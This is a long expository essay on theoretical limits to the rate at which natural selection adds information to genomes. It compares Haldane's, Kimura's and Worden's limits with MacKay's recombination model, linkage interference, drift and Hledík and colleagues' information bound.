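Let *u* be the number of mutations per offspring and *d* the amount by which the good fraction exceeds one half (here 0.25). The number of good sites changes by about √*u* − 2*du* per generation. This gain is largest when *u* = 1/(16*d*<sup>2</sup>), where it equals 1/(8*d*). As the genome improves, *d* grows and progress slows because more of the mutations do harm.

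We can convert good sites into bits by counting the possible genomes with each number of good sites. There are about a third as many with 7,501 good sites as with 7,500, so one more good site adds log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6, bits. Gaining half a site per generation therefore adds about 0.8 bits per generation. When the genome is barely better than random, good sites accumulate much faster, but each adds very little information, and the rate is about 0.7 bits per generation. When 90% of the sites are good, the population gains only 0.31 sites per generation, but each adds 3.2 bits, and the rate is about 1 bit per generation. By these formulas, going from a random genome of *G* sites to a perfect one, which holds *G* bits, takes about *G* generations.

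The model comes close to the theoretical maximum, but it generously assumes that selection ranks the offspring without error, every site contributes independently, and the mutation rate always has its best value. (The bell curve is also a poor approximation near the end, when most offspring have no new mutations.) A real asexual population would presumably gain less than 1 bit per generation. When MacKay added recombination but kept the additive fitness and the survival of the better half, he got a far higher rate.

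### Replies to Haldane

George Williams, whose ceiling Yudkowsky borrowed, also argued that a species cannot replace very many alleles at once. Nelson (2015) works through the argument in *Haldane's Dilemma*, a defence of Haldane's limit. Suppose that better alleles are spreading at 10,000 places in the genome, that lacking any one of them lowers fitness by 1%, and that the average animal lacks 1,000. Its fitness is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, of that of an animal with all the better alleles. If the average animal left one offspring, one with all the better alleles would leave over 23,000, which no mammal could do.

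The population geneticist Warren Ewens replied that the perfect animal does not exist. If the 10,000 places vary independently, the number of missing alleles has a standard deviation of 30. The best animal in a million is about 4.9 standard deviations from the average, so it still lacks about 850 alleles. It needs a little over four times as many offspring as the average animal, instead of 23,000 times as many. In *Substitution load revisited*, Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) apply Haldane's 10% to the best animal that actually exists. They report that, for alleles with a 1% advantage, a species can complete a replacement about every 20 generations, instead of Haldane's 300.

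Even if Ewens's reply is right, organisms with the old allele must still leave fewer descendants during each replacement, and others must produce enough extra offspring to compensate. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each rederived the limit on this basis. If every adult has *k* offspring that would survive in the absence of selection, their models allow one replacement every ln(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>)/ln *k* generations, where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the allele's starting frequency. For an allele that starts at one in 10,000, that is 97 generations when *k* is 1.1 (which matches Haldane's 10%) and 13 when *k* is 2. Measured in bits, as Kimura did, the rate is log<sub>2</sub> *k* per generation, whatever the starting frequency. Two offspring per survivor give 1 bit and eight give 3, so the limits of Kimura, Worden, Nei and Felsenstein are all versions of one formula.

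That formula adds up the deaths gene by gene, as if each death could contribute to only one replacement. John Sved and colleagues challenged this assumption in 1967, and John Maynard Smith did the same in 1968. If animals compete for limited food or territory, survival may depend on how they rank against each other. Under truncation selection, a fixed fraction of the population, made up of the fittest animals, reproduces and the rest do not. Each animal below the cutoff fails to pass on any of its bad alleles, so selection acts against all of them at once.

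Suppose the 100 questions in Wei Dai's exam are genes, each with equally common good and bad alleles and one copy per animal. Removing the half of the population with the fewest good alleles raises the average from 50 good alleles to about 54. If the same number of deaths removed only the animals with the bad allele of one particular gene, the average would rise only to 50.5. Selecting on all the genes together therefore gains the population about eight times as many good alleles, but in this first generation neither kind of selection supplies more than 1 bit to a single genome.

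Truncation selection works this well only while animals differ a lot in their number of good alleles. Each round of selection reduces those differences, and recombination has to restore them. Matheson and colleagues also point out that Maynard Smith's model assumed the surviving half could always produce enough young to refill the population. This makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from the way the genes combined and how much from unlimited fertility.

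Epistasis can also raise the cost. Kimura and Crow calculated it for two alleles that each start at one in 1,000. Without any interaction, the cost of both spreading through the population is 13.8. If having both adds an advantage 100 times as large as the advantage of having either one alone, the cost rises to 248, because at first only about one organism in a million has both, so selection rarely acts on the pair. If either allele alone does as much good as both together, the cost falls to 6.9. Ewens's objection applies to these figures too, because they compare the population with the best combination even when almost no organism has it. But they show that epistasis is not a general answer to Haldane.

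Another reply is that most young animals and seeds die anyway. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* makes this argument. Poor genotypes cause extra deaths under hard selection. Under soft selection, the number of available places is limited, and genes only influence which individuals fill them. If an oak wood has room for one seedling in 1,000, the other 999 will die whether or not they differ genetically, so a useful allele can spread without any extra deaths.

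Haldane saw part of this when he noted that if overcrowding and disease kill 90% of a moth's caterpillars, birds can still select among the adults that emerge. With soft selection, far more than 10% of deaths could be selective, but the number of offspring still limits the gain. In a species where each adult has ten young and one survives, an asexual population can gain at most log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.3, bits per generation, even if all nine deaths are selective.

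More than three decades after his first estimate, Kimura still defended a limit, but a much looser one. In *Limitations of Darwinian Selection in a Finite Population*, Kimura (1995) puts the number of genes at which better alleles can spread at the same time below −(*N*<sub>e</sub>/2) ln(1 − *L*). Here *L* is the loss of fitness due to the replacements, and *N*<sub>e</sub> is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift. With an *N*<sub>e</sub> of 10,000 and an *L* of one half, the formula allows nearly 3,500 genes at once.

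For decades, hardly anyone checked Haldane's 10%. Matheson and colleagues did so with data on 517 inbred lines of thale cress, a small weed, which other researchers had grown in eight combinations of location, water supply and planting density. They counted a death as selective if it would not have occurred had every line died at the same rate as the best one. The share of selective deaths ranged from 8.5% to 95% and was highest among densely planted, poorly watered plants in Madrid. The plants were grown in pots, and Matheson and colleagues caution that in the wild more deaths may have nothing to do with genes. They also conclude that there is no general formula for the speed limit when selection acts at more than one stage of life, because deaths at one stage can leave more room for survivors at the next.

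## How sexual recombination changes the rate

In MacKay's asexual population, all new differences among offspring come from mutations, most of which are harmful. Sexual reproduction also makes offspring differ by reshuffling the parents' existing alleles, which does no harm on average. MacKay (2003), in *Information Theory, Inference and Learning Algorithms*, calculated how much faster this lets a population improve.

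### Four children per couple

MacKay keeps the *G* good or bad sites and the survival of the fitter half, but the organisms now pair off at random and each couple has four children. Each organism has one copy of the genome. At each site, a child copies either parent with equal probability, independently of neighbouring sites. The simplest version has no mutation.

Suppose two parents each have the good allele at a fraction *f* of their *G* sites. At about *f*<sup>2</sup>*G* sites both parents have it, so the child gets it. At about 2*f*(1 − *f*)*G* sites only one parent has it, and the child gets it half the time. The average child therefore has *f*<sup>2</sup>*G* + *f*(1 − *f*)*G* = *fG* good sites, as many as each parent.

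The coin flips also spread the children out. The variance of *n* coin flips is *n*/4, so the variance within a family is ½*f*(1 − *f*)*G*. Differences between families raise the standard deviation by about another tenth. Keeping the better half of the children then raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, as it did in the asexual population, and the result is

gain in good sites per generation ≈ 0.62 √(*f*(1 − *f*)*G*).

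In the asexual example, a population with 10,000 sites, 7,500 of them good, gained at most half a good site per generation. With recombination the same population gains 27. The advantage also grows with the size of the genome. With 100 million sites, the number of functional bases in Yudkowsky's calculation, the population gains about 3,100 good sites per generation when half the alleles are good, and about 620 when 99% are. (The same square root lies behind the inverse-square law in Wei Dai's simulation of how much a population can maintain.)

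MacKay converts this into bits by counting a site as 0 bits when half the population has the good allele and as 1 bit when everyone does. Going from half good to all good therefore adds *G*/2 good sites and *G* bits, or about 2 bits per good site. On this measure, the population with 100 million sites gains about 6,200 bits per generation when half the alleles are good and about 1,200 when 99% are.

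MacKay checked the formula with a simulation of 1,000 organisms with 1,000 sites each, half of them good at the start. The population came close to perfection in about 80 generations, as the formula predicts. A population with *G* sites per organism takes about 2.5√*G* generations to go from half good to all good. For 100 million sites that is 25,000 generations, whereas an asexual population would need about 100 million generations.

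Recombination has its greatest advantage over mutation when a genome is close to its optimum. When nearly every site is good, nearly every mutation that affects fitness is harmful, but a child of two good parents is still as likely to be better than their average as worse. *Mutation and recombination* (LIMS, 2026), the announcement of a talk by Roman Belavkin at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, likewise says that mutation helps less as a sequence approaches its target, while recombination remains as likely to help as to harm.

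### Thousands of bits of what?

In 2007, readers of *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued about whether MacKay was measuring the right kind of information. A commenter named Rolf complained that MacKay had no coherent concept of information. If a hard drive holds 100 megabytes of random data, half the bits will be right by chance. Rolf thought MacKay would have to count this as 50 megabytes of useful information, even though nobody knows which bits are right.

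Another commenter, Cyan, pointed out that MacKay defines information using the frequency of each allele in a population, so a population of random hard drives would have none. Rolf replied that the information a species holds collectively was irrelevant, because an organism's complexity depends on the information in its own genome. He then asked, more precisely, whether the uncertainty about the genome of one organism picked at random from MacKay's population falls by more than about 1 bit per generation. Cyan held that Yudkowsky's claim was about the gene pool, not single genomes.

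If the good allele has frequency *f* at a site, the remaining uncertainty there is *H*(*f*) = −*f* log<sub>2</sub> *f* − (1 − *f*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *f*), and a single genome holds 1 − *H*(*f*) bits of information at that site. The information grows very slowly while *f* is close to 50%. In the first generation, a genome of 100 million sites gains less than half a bit in total, so Rolf's suspicion is right at this stage and MacKay's figure of 6,200 is very misleading.

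But the small biases build on each other. After 100 generations the good alleles have a frequency of about 50.3%, and a single genome holds about 2,800 bits. An asexual population in which half the offspring die could have gained at most 100 bits in that time. Later in the climb, one genome gains even more per generation than MacKay's measure shows:

| Share of alleles that are good | Good sites gained per generation | Bits gained, MacKay's measure | Bits gained by a single genome |
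| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,100 | 6,200 | less than 1 |
| 60% | 3,100 | 6,100 | 1,800 |
| 75% | 2,700 | 5,400 | 4,300 |
| 90% | 1,900 | 3,700 | 5,900 |
| 99% | 620 | 1,200 | 4,100 |

The last column treats the sites as independent, which is roughly true when they recombine freely. Both measures start at zero and end at 100 million bits, so their average gain over the whole period is the same, about 4,000 bits per generation.

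In the 2022 postscript, Worden also calls MacKay's information undefinable, because only a privileged observer could tell the good sites from the bad ones. That seems too strong, since the environment determines which allele is better whether or not anyone knows it. We can also restate the model in terms of the visible traits Worden prefers, by supposing that each site sets the colour of one spot on an animal's skin. Worden's measure, which adds up how narrowly the animals cluster on each trait, then gives the same numbers as the last column. If a population like MacKay's existed, it would break Worden's speed limit by Worden's own measure.

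Worden's 1995 paper found that sex makes no difference to the rate. MacKay thought this was because Worden had made an organism's chance of having children depend only on its own genes, and not on how it compares with its competitors. Worden calls this explanation a red herring, and he is probably right, since recombination raises the rate even without direct competition. Wei Dai gave a better explanation in 2007. In the part of the derivation he quoted, Worden follows each genotype as it pairs up with others, but the genotypes don't exchange any alleles, so sex could hardly help. The remaining disagreement is about whether MacKay's other assumptions resemble anything in nature.

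### Selection without a perfect ranking

Like the asexual model, MacKay's sexual model assumes that selection ranks the offspring without error.

A more realistic version lets each good allele raise an organism's expected number of offspring by the same small percentage. The logarithm of fitness then goes up by a fixed amount *s* per good allele. By Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem", which Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, use for the same purpose, average log fitness rises in each generation by its heritable variance. If the sites are independent, that variance is *s*<sup>2</sup>*f*(1 − *f*)*G*. Dividing by *s* gives the gain in good sites, which we can write as

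σ √(*f*(1 − *f*)*G*),

where σ is the heritable standard deviation of log fitness. This is MacKay's formula with σ in place of 0.62.

The scaling with the square root of *G* therefore doesn't depend on truncation selection. If most deaths are accidents and σ is only 0.1, a population with 100 million sites, half of them good, still gains 500 good sites per generation, a sixth of MacKay's figure. A poor ranking slows evolution, but the rate stays far above the asexual rate.

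### Running out of good alleles

A more important factor is that MacKay's population starts with useful variation at every site. Half the organisms already have the good allele at each site, so selection only has to make it more common. Recombination can bring good alleles together but can't create new ones. Once every existing good allele has spread to the whole population, the offspring of any couple are all the same and progress stops.

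Real populations have much less variation. Two human genomes differ at only about one base in 1,000. If 100 million sites affected fitness and varied by this much, MacKay's formula would give about 140 good sites per generation instead of 3,100. Even 140 is probably too high, because purifying selection reduces variation at such sites, and much of what remains consists of recent harmful mutations. Removing these mutations restores information that the population had before, rather than adding new information.

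In the long run, the rate therefore depends on how often new useful mutations arise. According to Yudkowsky's *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, with random mating and perfect selection, the rate of gain grows with the square root of the number of useful mutations entering the population.

The square root comes from competition between the mutations. The more of them are spreading at once, the more organisms differ in other ways that affect survival, and the less any one mutation affects who survives. Most new mutations then disappear by chance while they are still rare. If 100 useful mutations arise in the population each generation, roughly 10 will spread to everyone, and if 400 arise, roughly 20 will. When useful mutations are so rare that they hardly ever overlap, this competition disappears, but the rate at which they arise still limits how fast the population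 can gain them. If one arises every ten generations, the population will gain fewer than one every ten generations, with or without sex.

Rousselle, Simion and colleagues (2020), in *Is adaptation limited by mutation?*, estimated how quickly beneficial amino acid changes had accumulated in the proteins of 50 animal species from ten distantly related groups. Among closely related species, those with more genetic diversity had adapted faster, as we would expect if useful mutations are in short supply. The relationship was more complicated across longer timescales, so the shortage may not be general.

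The formula also holds only for populations larger than about √*G*, which is 10,000 in MacKay's model with 100 million sites. When half the alleles in that model are good, each good allele raises an organism's relative success by only about one part in 8,000, and in a small population drift outweighs such a small advantage. Worden cites an estimate that early humans had a breeding population of about 10,000.

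### Neighbours on the same chromosome

MacKay lets every site recombine independently of all the others. On real chromosomes, linkage keeps a new allele with its neighbours for many generations.

Suppose a useful mutation arises on one copy of a chromosome while a useful allele at another site is already spreading on other copies. The new allele has to get onto a chromosome with the other one, or it will probably disappear as the other takes over. If the two sites are far apart, a crossover will soon put the two alleles together, but if the sites are close, a crossover between them may come too late.

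Weissman and Barton calculated how much this slows adaptation, measuring distance along the chromosome in centimorgans. One centimorgan is the distance over which a crossover happens in about 1% of transmissions from parent to child, and 100 centimorgans make a Morgan. In their model every mutation is useful, and the supply never runs out. An allele is most vulnerable while it is rare, but it interferes most with others once it is moderately common. They could therefore treat the survival of a rare allele as a matter of chance, with odds that depend on the common alleles around it.

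Let *x* be the number of replacements per Morgan per generation that would occur without any interference. The actual number is then about

*x*/(1 + 2*x*).

When replacements are rare, interference hardly matters. At *x* = 0.1 the result is 0.083. At *x* = 1 it is 0.33, so two thirds of the potential replacements fail. However large *x* becomes, the result never exceeds 0.5, which is one replacement per centimorgan every 200 generations. Near this limit, more mutations, a larger population or stronger selection make very little difference, because crossovers limit the rate.

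The human genome is roughly 3,500 centimorgans long, which gives a limit of about 17.5 replacements per generation. If each replacement changes one base and supplies the full 2 bits, the limit is about 35 bits per generation, far below MacKay's thousands but far above 1.

In simulations with very strong interference, the rate kept rising above the limit, though very slowly. In one, interference cut a new allele's chance of spreading about fifteenfold, but that chance was still about twice what the formula predicts. But Weissman and Barton call their model a best case, because it leaves out harmful mutations, useful mutations that hinder each other, and the possibility that useful mutations are rare.

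They also found that alleles interfere with each other even if they are on different chromosomes. A new allele may start out in an animal with otherwise poor genes, and the first few animals that carry it may die for reasons unrelated to it. Monogamy makes this worse, because all of an animal's offspring then get their other genes from the same mate.

MacKay's population largely avoids these problems because every good allele starts out common. Half the organisms have it, alongside many different neighbouring alleles, so the loss of any one chromosome can't eliminate it. His result therefore applies to populations that already have a lot of useful variation, which can adapt very quickly for a while by using up that variation, as when farmers breed for a new trait. The other result applies when a population depends on new mutations, and linkage then limits how fast it can adapt, unless the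 supply of mutations limits it first.

*Coalescence, genetic diversity in sexual populations under selection* (2013) shows that when adaptation depends on a great many mutations with tiny effects, the rate of adaptation grows with the square root of the recombination rate, so four times as many crossovers only double it. The paper derives this by comparing the sexual population to an asexual one with suitably rescaled parameters.

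Even a little recombination can greatly speed up evolution. Some bacteria reproduce without sex but take up DNA from their surroundings. Cohen and Kessler modelled this with additive fitness in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* and found that populations of intermediate size evolved much faster.

### Does fitness add up?

Worden objects mainly to additive fitness, calling it absurd in the postscript. In MacKay's model, you could swap a good site with a bad one anywhere in the genome without affecting fitness. But whether a protein works depends on how its whole chain of amino acids folds, so evolution can't build an enzyme by acquiring good bases one at a time, each adding a little fitness.

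Genes also depend on each other. Worden gives the example of the Krebs cycle, a loop of chemical reactions that supplies cells with energy. Each reaction needs its own enzymes, and if one reaction fails, the whole cycle stops. Similarly, nerve cells of type A in a brain may have to connect to type B but not to C or D. According to Worden, a single mistake ruins such a design.

MacKay admitted that the model was crude, but claimed only that fitness is roughly additive locally, meaning that many small changes to an existing genome are possible and that their effects approximately add up. Every animal in a living population already has enzymes that fold and a working Krebs cycle, so the rate depends on how the differences between animals combine, and those differences are mostly small. MacKay also tried a version in which fitness included the products of pairs of sites, and the population still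 gained on the order of √*G* per generation. Worden replied that this version is still essentially additive.

Evidence from breeding mostly supports MacKay here. Weissman and Barton use the infinitesimal model, in which children's trait values form a bell curve around the average of their parents' values. They note that for many traits in sexual populations, the model predicts the response to selection quite well. If traits depended mainly on interactions between genes, children would often be very different from what their parents' average suggests, and the model would predict poorly.

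Some of Worden's points don't affect the rate. One is that the fitness contributions of different enzymes should at least multiply. If each good allele multiplies fitness by the same factor, the animals rank in the same order as they would if each added the same amount, so truncation selection gives the same result.

Worden also finds it an incredible coincidence that MacKay's model has up to 2<sup>*G*</sup> different organisms but only about *G* levels of fitness. The model has so few levels only because MacKay gave every site the same weight. Slightly different weights would remove the ties in fitness without changing how the gain grows with genome size, as long as a few sites don't dominate.

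Additivity becomes much less plausible when evolution has to get from one design to a very different one. *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* (Andrews and Salzberg, 2004) extends MacKay's model to a simple case of epistasis. The sites come in pairs, each site has the value 0 or 1, and a pair is good if its two values match. If 0 and 1 are equally common, half the pairs match after random recombination, however many matched before. Recombination therefore breaks up good pairs as fast as selection collects them, and the population makes no progress.

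Progress begins once one value gets ahead by chance. The model's equations imply that its lead at first grows by about 4% per generation with 1,000 sites, but by only about 0.01% with 100 million. At that slower rate, the lead takes around 6,000 generations to double. This is only a toy model, but it shows that recombination can do harm when alleles work well only in particular combinations.

Epistasis can also make it hard to find the best combination by any method. In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, Kaznatcheev applies the theory of computation to fitness landscapes, which assign a fitness to every possible genome. A genome is a local peak if no single change improves it. Kaznatcheev shows that on some landscapes no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in a feasible time, although biologists had generally assumed that natural selection reaches one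 fairly quickly unless something interferes. These landscapes include pairs of changes that each do harm alone but help together. Even without such pairs, a population that fixes one mutation at a time may need an infeasible number of steps to reach the only peak.

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) similarly conclude in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* that, on many fitness landscapes, the time a population needs to find a new function grows exponentially with the length of the sequence that has to adapt, even when selection favors the right direction over a broad region.

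It isn't clear how common hard landscapes are in nature. Kaznatcheev suggests candidates ranging from single genes to complex organisms, but the proofs only show that such landscapes are possible. The proofs also concern whether a population can reach a peak, not how fast it improves. A population on a hard landscape can keep improving indefinitely because it never reaches the peak.

Evolution may avoid many difficult searches by combining parts that already work. Potter (2026), in *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition*, recalls a simulation of technological evolution by the economist Brian Arthur. It started with simple logic gates, randomly combined components that had proved useful, and eventually produced circuits as complicated as a 4-bit adder. If genes form similar modules, most strong interactions are within a module, so reshuffling whole modules would be closer to MacKay's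 additive case than Worden's examples suggest.

### Forty bits in one generation

Worden used an example to argue that MacKay's rate is absurd. Suppose that a new sense organ, such as a detector of electric fields in a fish, needs 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20%. The right combination would turn up by chance in only about one fish in 10<sup>12</sup>, so the organ presumably has to evolve in steps. If there are ten steps of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%, then each step starts with one fish in 16 and takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. All ten steps take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden objects that the whole organ could evolve in a single generation at MacKay's rate.

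MacKay's model doesn't imply this, because its thousands of bits are spread over the whole genome. With 100 million sites, each good allele becomes only about 0.003 percentage points more common per generation. If the organ depends on 40 particular sites and half of them are good to begin with, the average fish has 20 good ones before a generation of selection and about 20.001 afterwards. Completing the organ would take around 25,000 generations, much longer than Worden's estimate, but in that time the population would also perfect every other trait in the genome.

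Worden could not think of a way for sex to speed up the spread of a better variant through a population, and there may be none for a single variant. But sex allows many variants to spread at the same time. If each of the ten steps helps regardless of the others, the organ takes about 130 generations instead of 1,300, a rate of 0.3 bits per generation, and other organs can improve in parallel. If each step helps only after the previous one is in place, Worden's rate of 0.03 bits per generation is right. This kind of dependence between genetic changes, called epistasis, therefore strongly affects how quickly one complicated organ can evolve, but has less effect on how much information a genome gains in total.

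Worden's remarks on language contain the same misunderstanding. Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues have proposed that "merge", a mental operation that combines words into larger units, appeared in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. Worden calculates that a change needing 24 bits of new design would have had only about a one in 2,000 chance of appearing in a population of 10,000. Worden is wrong to add that MacKay's rate, if it were correct, could make the theory plausible, because many tiny changes in allele frequencies don't add up to one large change in one person.

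### What faster evolution would mean for the brain

The postscript also uses the speed limit to estimate how much design information an animal brain can contain. Worden estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since complex brains evolved, over 500 million years ago. If the whole body gains at most about 1 bit per generation and the brain gets a tenth of that, the design of any animal brain contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

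This estimate depends entirely on the 1-bit limit. If a genome like ours gained the 35 bits per generation that linkage would allow, and a tenth of that went to the brain, the brain's share over the same period would be about 44 megabytes, more than Yudkowsky's ceiling for the entire body. The real figure may be much lower, because 35 bits is a best case and new information often replaces old. But the speed of selection is no longer a reason to think the brain's design must be small.

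Worden's conclusion that at most a few percent of the human brain's design is new holds up better. Worden's reason is that the human brain has expanded rapidly for only about 2 million years, less than 1% of the time that brains have existed. (The postscript equates this period with 10,000 generations, but at 20 years each it would be 100,000.) Even if our ancestors' brains gained 3.5 bits per generation, the total would be 350,000 bits, or 3.5% of Worden's 10 million. Humans could have gained considerably more only if most of the selection available to the whole body acted on the brain, or if much useful variation already existed when the expansion began.

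## Genetic drift, population size and the efficiency of weak selection

MacKay's fast rates need a large population, because in a small one drift outweighs the tiny advantage of each good allele. Drift has two opposing effects on the argument about the brain. It fills genomes with changes that selection did not cause, but it also lets weak selection gain information much more efficiently than the early limits suggest.

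### When chance decides

A new allele with no effect on fitness has a 1/*N* chance of spreading to everyone in a population with *N* copies of the gene. If each copy mutates with probability μ per generation, *N*μ new alleles arise each generation, and a fraction 1/*N* of them eventually take over. The *N* cancels, so neutral replacements accumulate at the mutation rate whatever the size of the population, as Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* explains.

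One copy of the human genome picks up about 30 new mutations per generation (3 billion bases at one error per 100 million). If nearly all of these are neutral, drift replaces about 30 bases per generation across the species, 9,000 times Haldane's rate of one per 300 generations. These replacements add no selected information, because a second run of evolution would replace different bases. Counting them at 2 bits per base would wrongly give a gain of 60 bits per generation.

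Kimura proposed the neutral theory in 1968 because early estimates of the rate of molecular evolution implied far more replacements than Haldane's cost seemed to permit. He concluded that selection has little or no effect on most of them. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, notes that biologists later had to re-evaluate the original arguments, but that the theory became an important baseline. Fruit of Preterition still presents neutrality as a necessary consequence of a limit on selection. That claim is too strong, because the calculation leaves out recombination and takes Haldane's cost as given.

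Tomoko Ohta later extended the theory to "nearly neutral" alleles, which have a very small effect on fitness. An allele's fate depends mostly on chance if its advantage is small compared with 1/*N*.

To see where this threshold comes from, take a population of 10,000 organisms with one copy of the genome each, and an allele at 50% with an advantage of one part in 10,000. In one generation, selection raises its frequency by 0.0025 percentage points, while drift typically moves it by 0.5 points in one direction or the other. Drift is 200 times stronger. But its steps partly cancel, so they add up only with the square root of time, whereas selection always pushes the same way. Over 10,000 generations, selection at this pace would add up to 25 points and drift to about 50, so the two have become comparable. (Fruit of Preterition equates the threshold with equal signal and noise in a single generation,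 but that would put it near 1/√*N*, or about 1% here.)

Standard formulas give these results for the same population, if mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions:

| Advantage of the better allele | Chance that a new copy spreads, compared with a neutral allele | Long-run chance that a genome has the better allele | Selected information at the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 times | 55% | 0.007 bits |
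| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3 times | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 times | almost 100% | almost 1 bit |

Slightly harmful alleles can also spread through the whole population. An allele that lowers fitness by one part in 10,000 still has nearly a third of a neutral allele's chance of doing so. Two genomes can therefore differ at many bases without differing much in selected information, which matters for any comparison of humans with chimpanzees.

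### How far selection shifts the outcome

The last column of the table uses the definition in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, which compares evolution with a replay in which selection is switched off. Hledík and colleagues write it as

*D* = Σ ψ log<sub>2</sub>(ψ/φ),

where φ is the probability of an outcome under mutation and drift alone, ψ is its probability when selection acts too, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. If selection changes nothing, *D* is zero. For the middle row of the table, φ is 50% for each allele, ψ is 88% for the better one and 12% for the worse, and *D* comes to 0.47 bits.

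The outcome can be the state of a population, the genome of one organism or a trait. In the population of forty from the first section, one genome holds about 0.44 bits, and the state of the population holds about 0.8. A trait can never hold more than the genome, and it holds less if different genomes can produce the same trait or if the environment adds noise to the trait. The inborn part of a brain is a trait, so any limit on information at the population level also applies to it.

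For some traits, researchers can measure what would happen without selection. They have put random DNA in front of genes in yeast and in the bacterium *E. coli* and recorded how active the genes become. If a cell needs a gene's activity to be in a range that one random sequence in 1,000 would produce, selection has to supply about 10 bits, however many bases are involved.

A measure of selection's effect should use evolution without selection as its baseline, because starting from an even spread over all possible genomes would count the effects of mutation as effects of selection. *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics* (2026) points out that a population can cluster on a few types even if all types are equally fit, because some mutations are more common than others.

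Peck and Waxman object that this baseline has a problem of its own. Suppose that mutation turns the good allele at a site into the bad one 1,000 times as often as the reverse. Without selection, about one genome in 1,000 would have the good allele. If selection makes that allele universal, the definition counts about 10 bits, but a site with two possible alleles can store at most 1 bit.

Their other main objection is about epistasis. In the extreme version of the NK model, a bacterium-sized genome gets stuck on a nearby peak after about 17 beneficial changes. If every replay starts near the same peak and stays there, almost all of the genome's 10 million bits eventually count as due to selection under the definition, because without selection the sequence would have drifted away.

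Both objections are correct, but I think they mainly affect what the number can be used for. It measures how much of the present sequence is due to selection, including accidents that selection has since preserved. A description of an equally good design could leave out those accidents and might be much shorter. Peck and Waxman's own measure is closer to the information needed for an equally good design. They ask what share of all possible organisms would be at least as fit as the one in question, and a share of one in 64 counts as roughly 6 bits.

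### A limit that grows with the population

Hledík and colleagues prove that, in each generation,

information gained ≤ *kN*⟨*C*⟩.

The information gained is the increase in *D* for the state of the population. *N* is the number of organisms, and *k* is the number of parents per offspring that selection helps determine, which is 1 in asexual reproduction and normally 2 in sexual reproduction. The product *kN* is the number of times per generation that an organism becomes a parent of some offspring.

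*C*, the cost of selection, is the amount of information in one such choice. Without selection, every organism would be equally likely to become the parent, and *C* measures how far selection departs from equal odds. If everyone has the same fitness, *C* is zero. If only the better half can become parents, and all of them have an equal chance, *C* is 1 bit. In general,

*C* = Σ *xw* log<sub>2</sub> *w*,

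where *x* is the share of the population with a certain genotype, *w* is the fitness of that genotype relative to the average, and the sum runs over all genotypes. The angle brackets mean an average over the states the population might be in, since drift makes its exact state unpredictable.

The proof relies on selection influencing the next generation only through the choice of parents. The information that accumulates therefore can't exceed the total information in those choices. Yudkowsky's 1 bit per generation becomes 1 bit per choice, and in a sexual population of 10,000 there are 20,000 choices per generation.

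Removing half of all organisms purely on genetic merit would be extremely strong selection. For a more modest example, suppose that relative fitness has a variance of 0.1, so that organisms typically differ from the average by about a third in their expected number of offspring. For differences of this size, *C* is roughly the variance divided by 2 ln 2, or 0.072 bits. With 10,000 organisms and two selected parents per offspring, the limit is

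2 × 10,000 × 0.072 ≈ 1,400 bits per generation.

A population ten times larger with the same fitness variance would have a limit ten times higher.

The limit of 1 bit per generation still holds for a single genome in an asexual population where half the offspring die. The formula allows such a population about 700 bits, but without recombination it can't combine them in one genome.

Sexual populations may not come close to 1,400 bits either. The variance in the formula includes only genetic differences in expected offspring, so if one animal has six young and another has none because of the weather, that adds nothing to *C*. Much of the genetic variance comes from harmful mutations, and removing them adds no new information. Once a population reaches its long-run balance, the cost of selection continues but the population gains no more information. Selection can also change direction and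 undo its earlier effects.

The supply of mutations is probably a more serious limit. In Hledík and colleagues' simulations of a single site, information builds up over roughly 1/μ generations, which is on the order of 100 million when μ is the human mutation rate. Worden allows about that many for the whole history of complex brains. Even if all 3 billion bases of a genome gained half a bit each in that time, the average would be only 15 bits per generation. Strongly favoured alleles spread much sooner, but Weissman and Barton showed that the number of crossovers limits how many can spread at once.

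Hledík and colleagues calculate from their formula that a sexual species with an effective population size of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits could gain 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in about a million generations. They add that this is unlikely to have happened. The formula is best read as showing only that population size and fitness variation alone don't limit the rate to anywhere near 1 bit per generation.

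### Why weak selection costs less

The same paper follows one new beneficial allele in a population of 100, with no further mutation. Drift alone would spread it to everyone with a probability of 1%. Selection raises this probability, and the information gained depends only on how far it does so. From the paper's formula and the usual approximation for an allele's chance of spreading, we get:

| Advantage | Chance of spreading to everyone | Information gained (bits) | Total cost, summed over generations | Bits per unit of cost |
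| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.009 | 0.0001 | about 95 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 0.08 | 0.001 | about 75 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.5 | 0.012 | about 40 |
| Only the organism with the new allele reproduces | 100% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1 |

Very weak selection can gain up to *N* bits per unit of cost (100 here), while the most extreme selection gains only 1. Extreme selection produces much more information from this one allele, but its cost is disproportionately higher.

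The difference arises because drift would eventually make one allele or another take over anyway, and weak selection only changes the odds of which one. Strong selection also makes the favored allele spread far faster than it would by chance, and it keeps acting when the allele is already common and unlikely to be lost. This changes how the population reaches its final state, but only the final state counts as information. Hledík and colleagues found that an allele can have the same chance of success with considerably less total selection if selection weakens once the allele has become common.

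According to Hledík and colleagues, this is why the limits of Kimura and Worden are so much stricter. Both used deterministic models, in which chance plays no part and the better allele always replaces the other. Selection then has to drive the whole replacement, as in the last row of the table.

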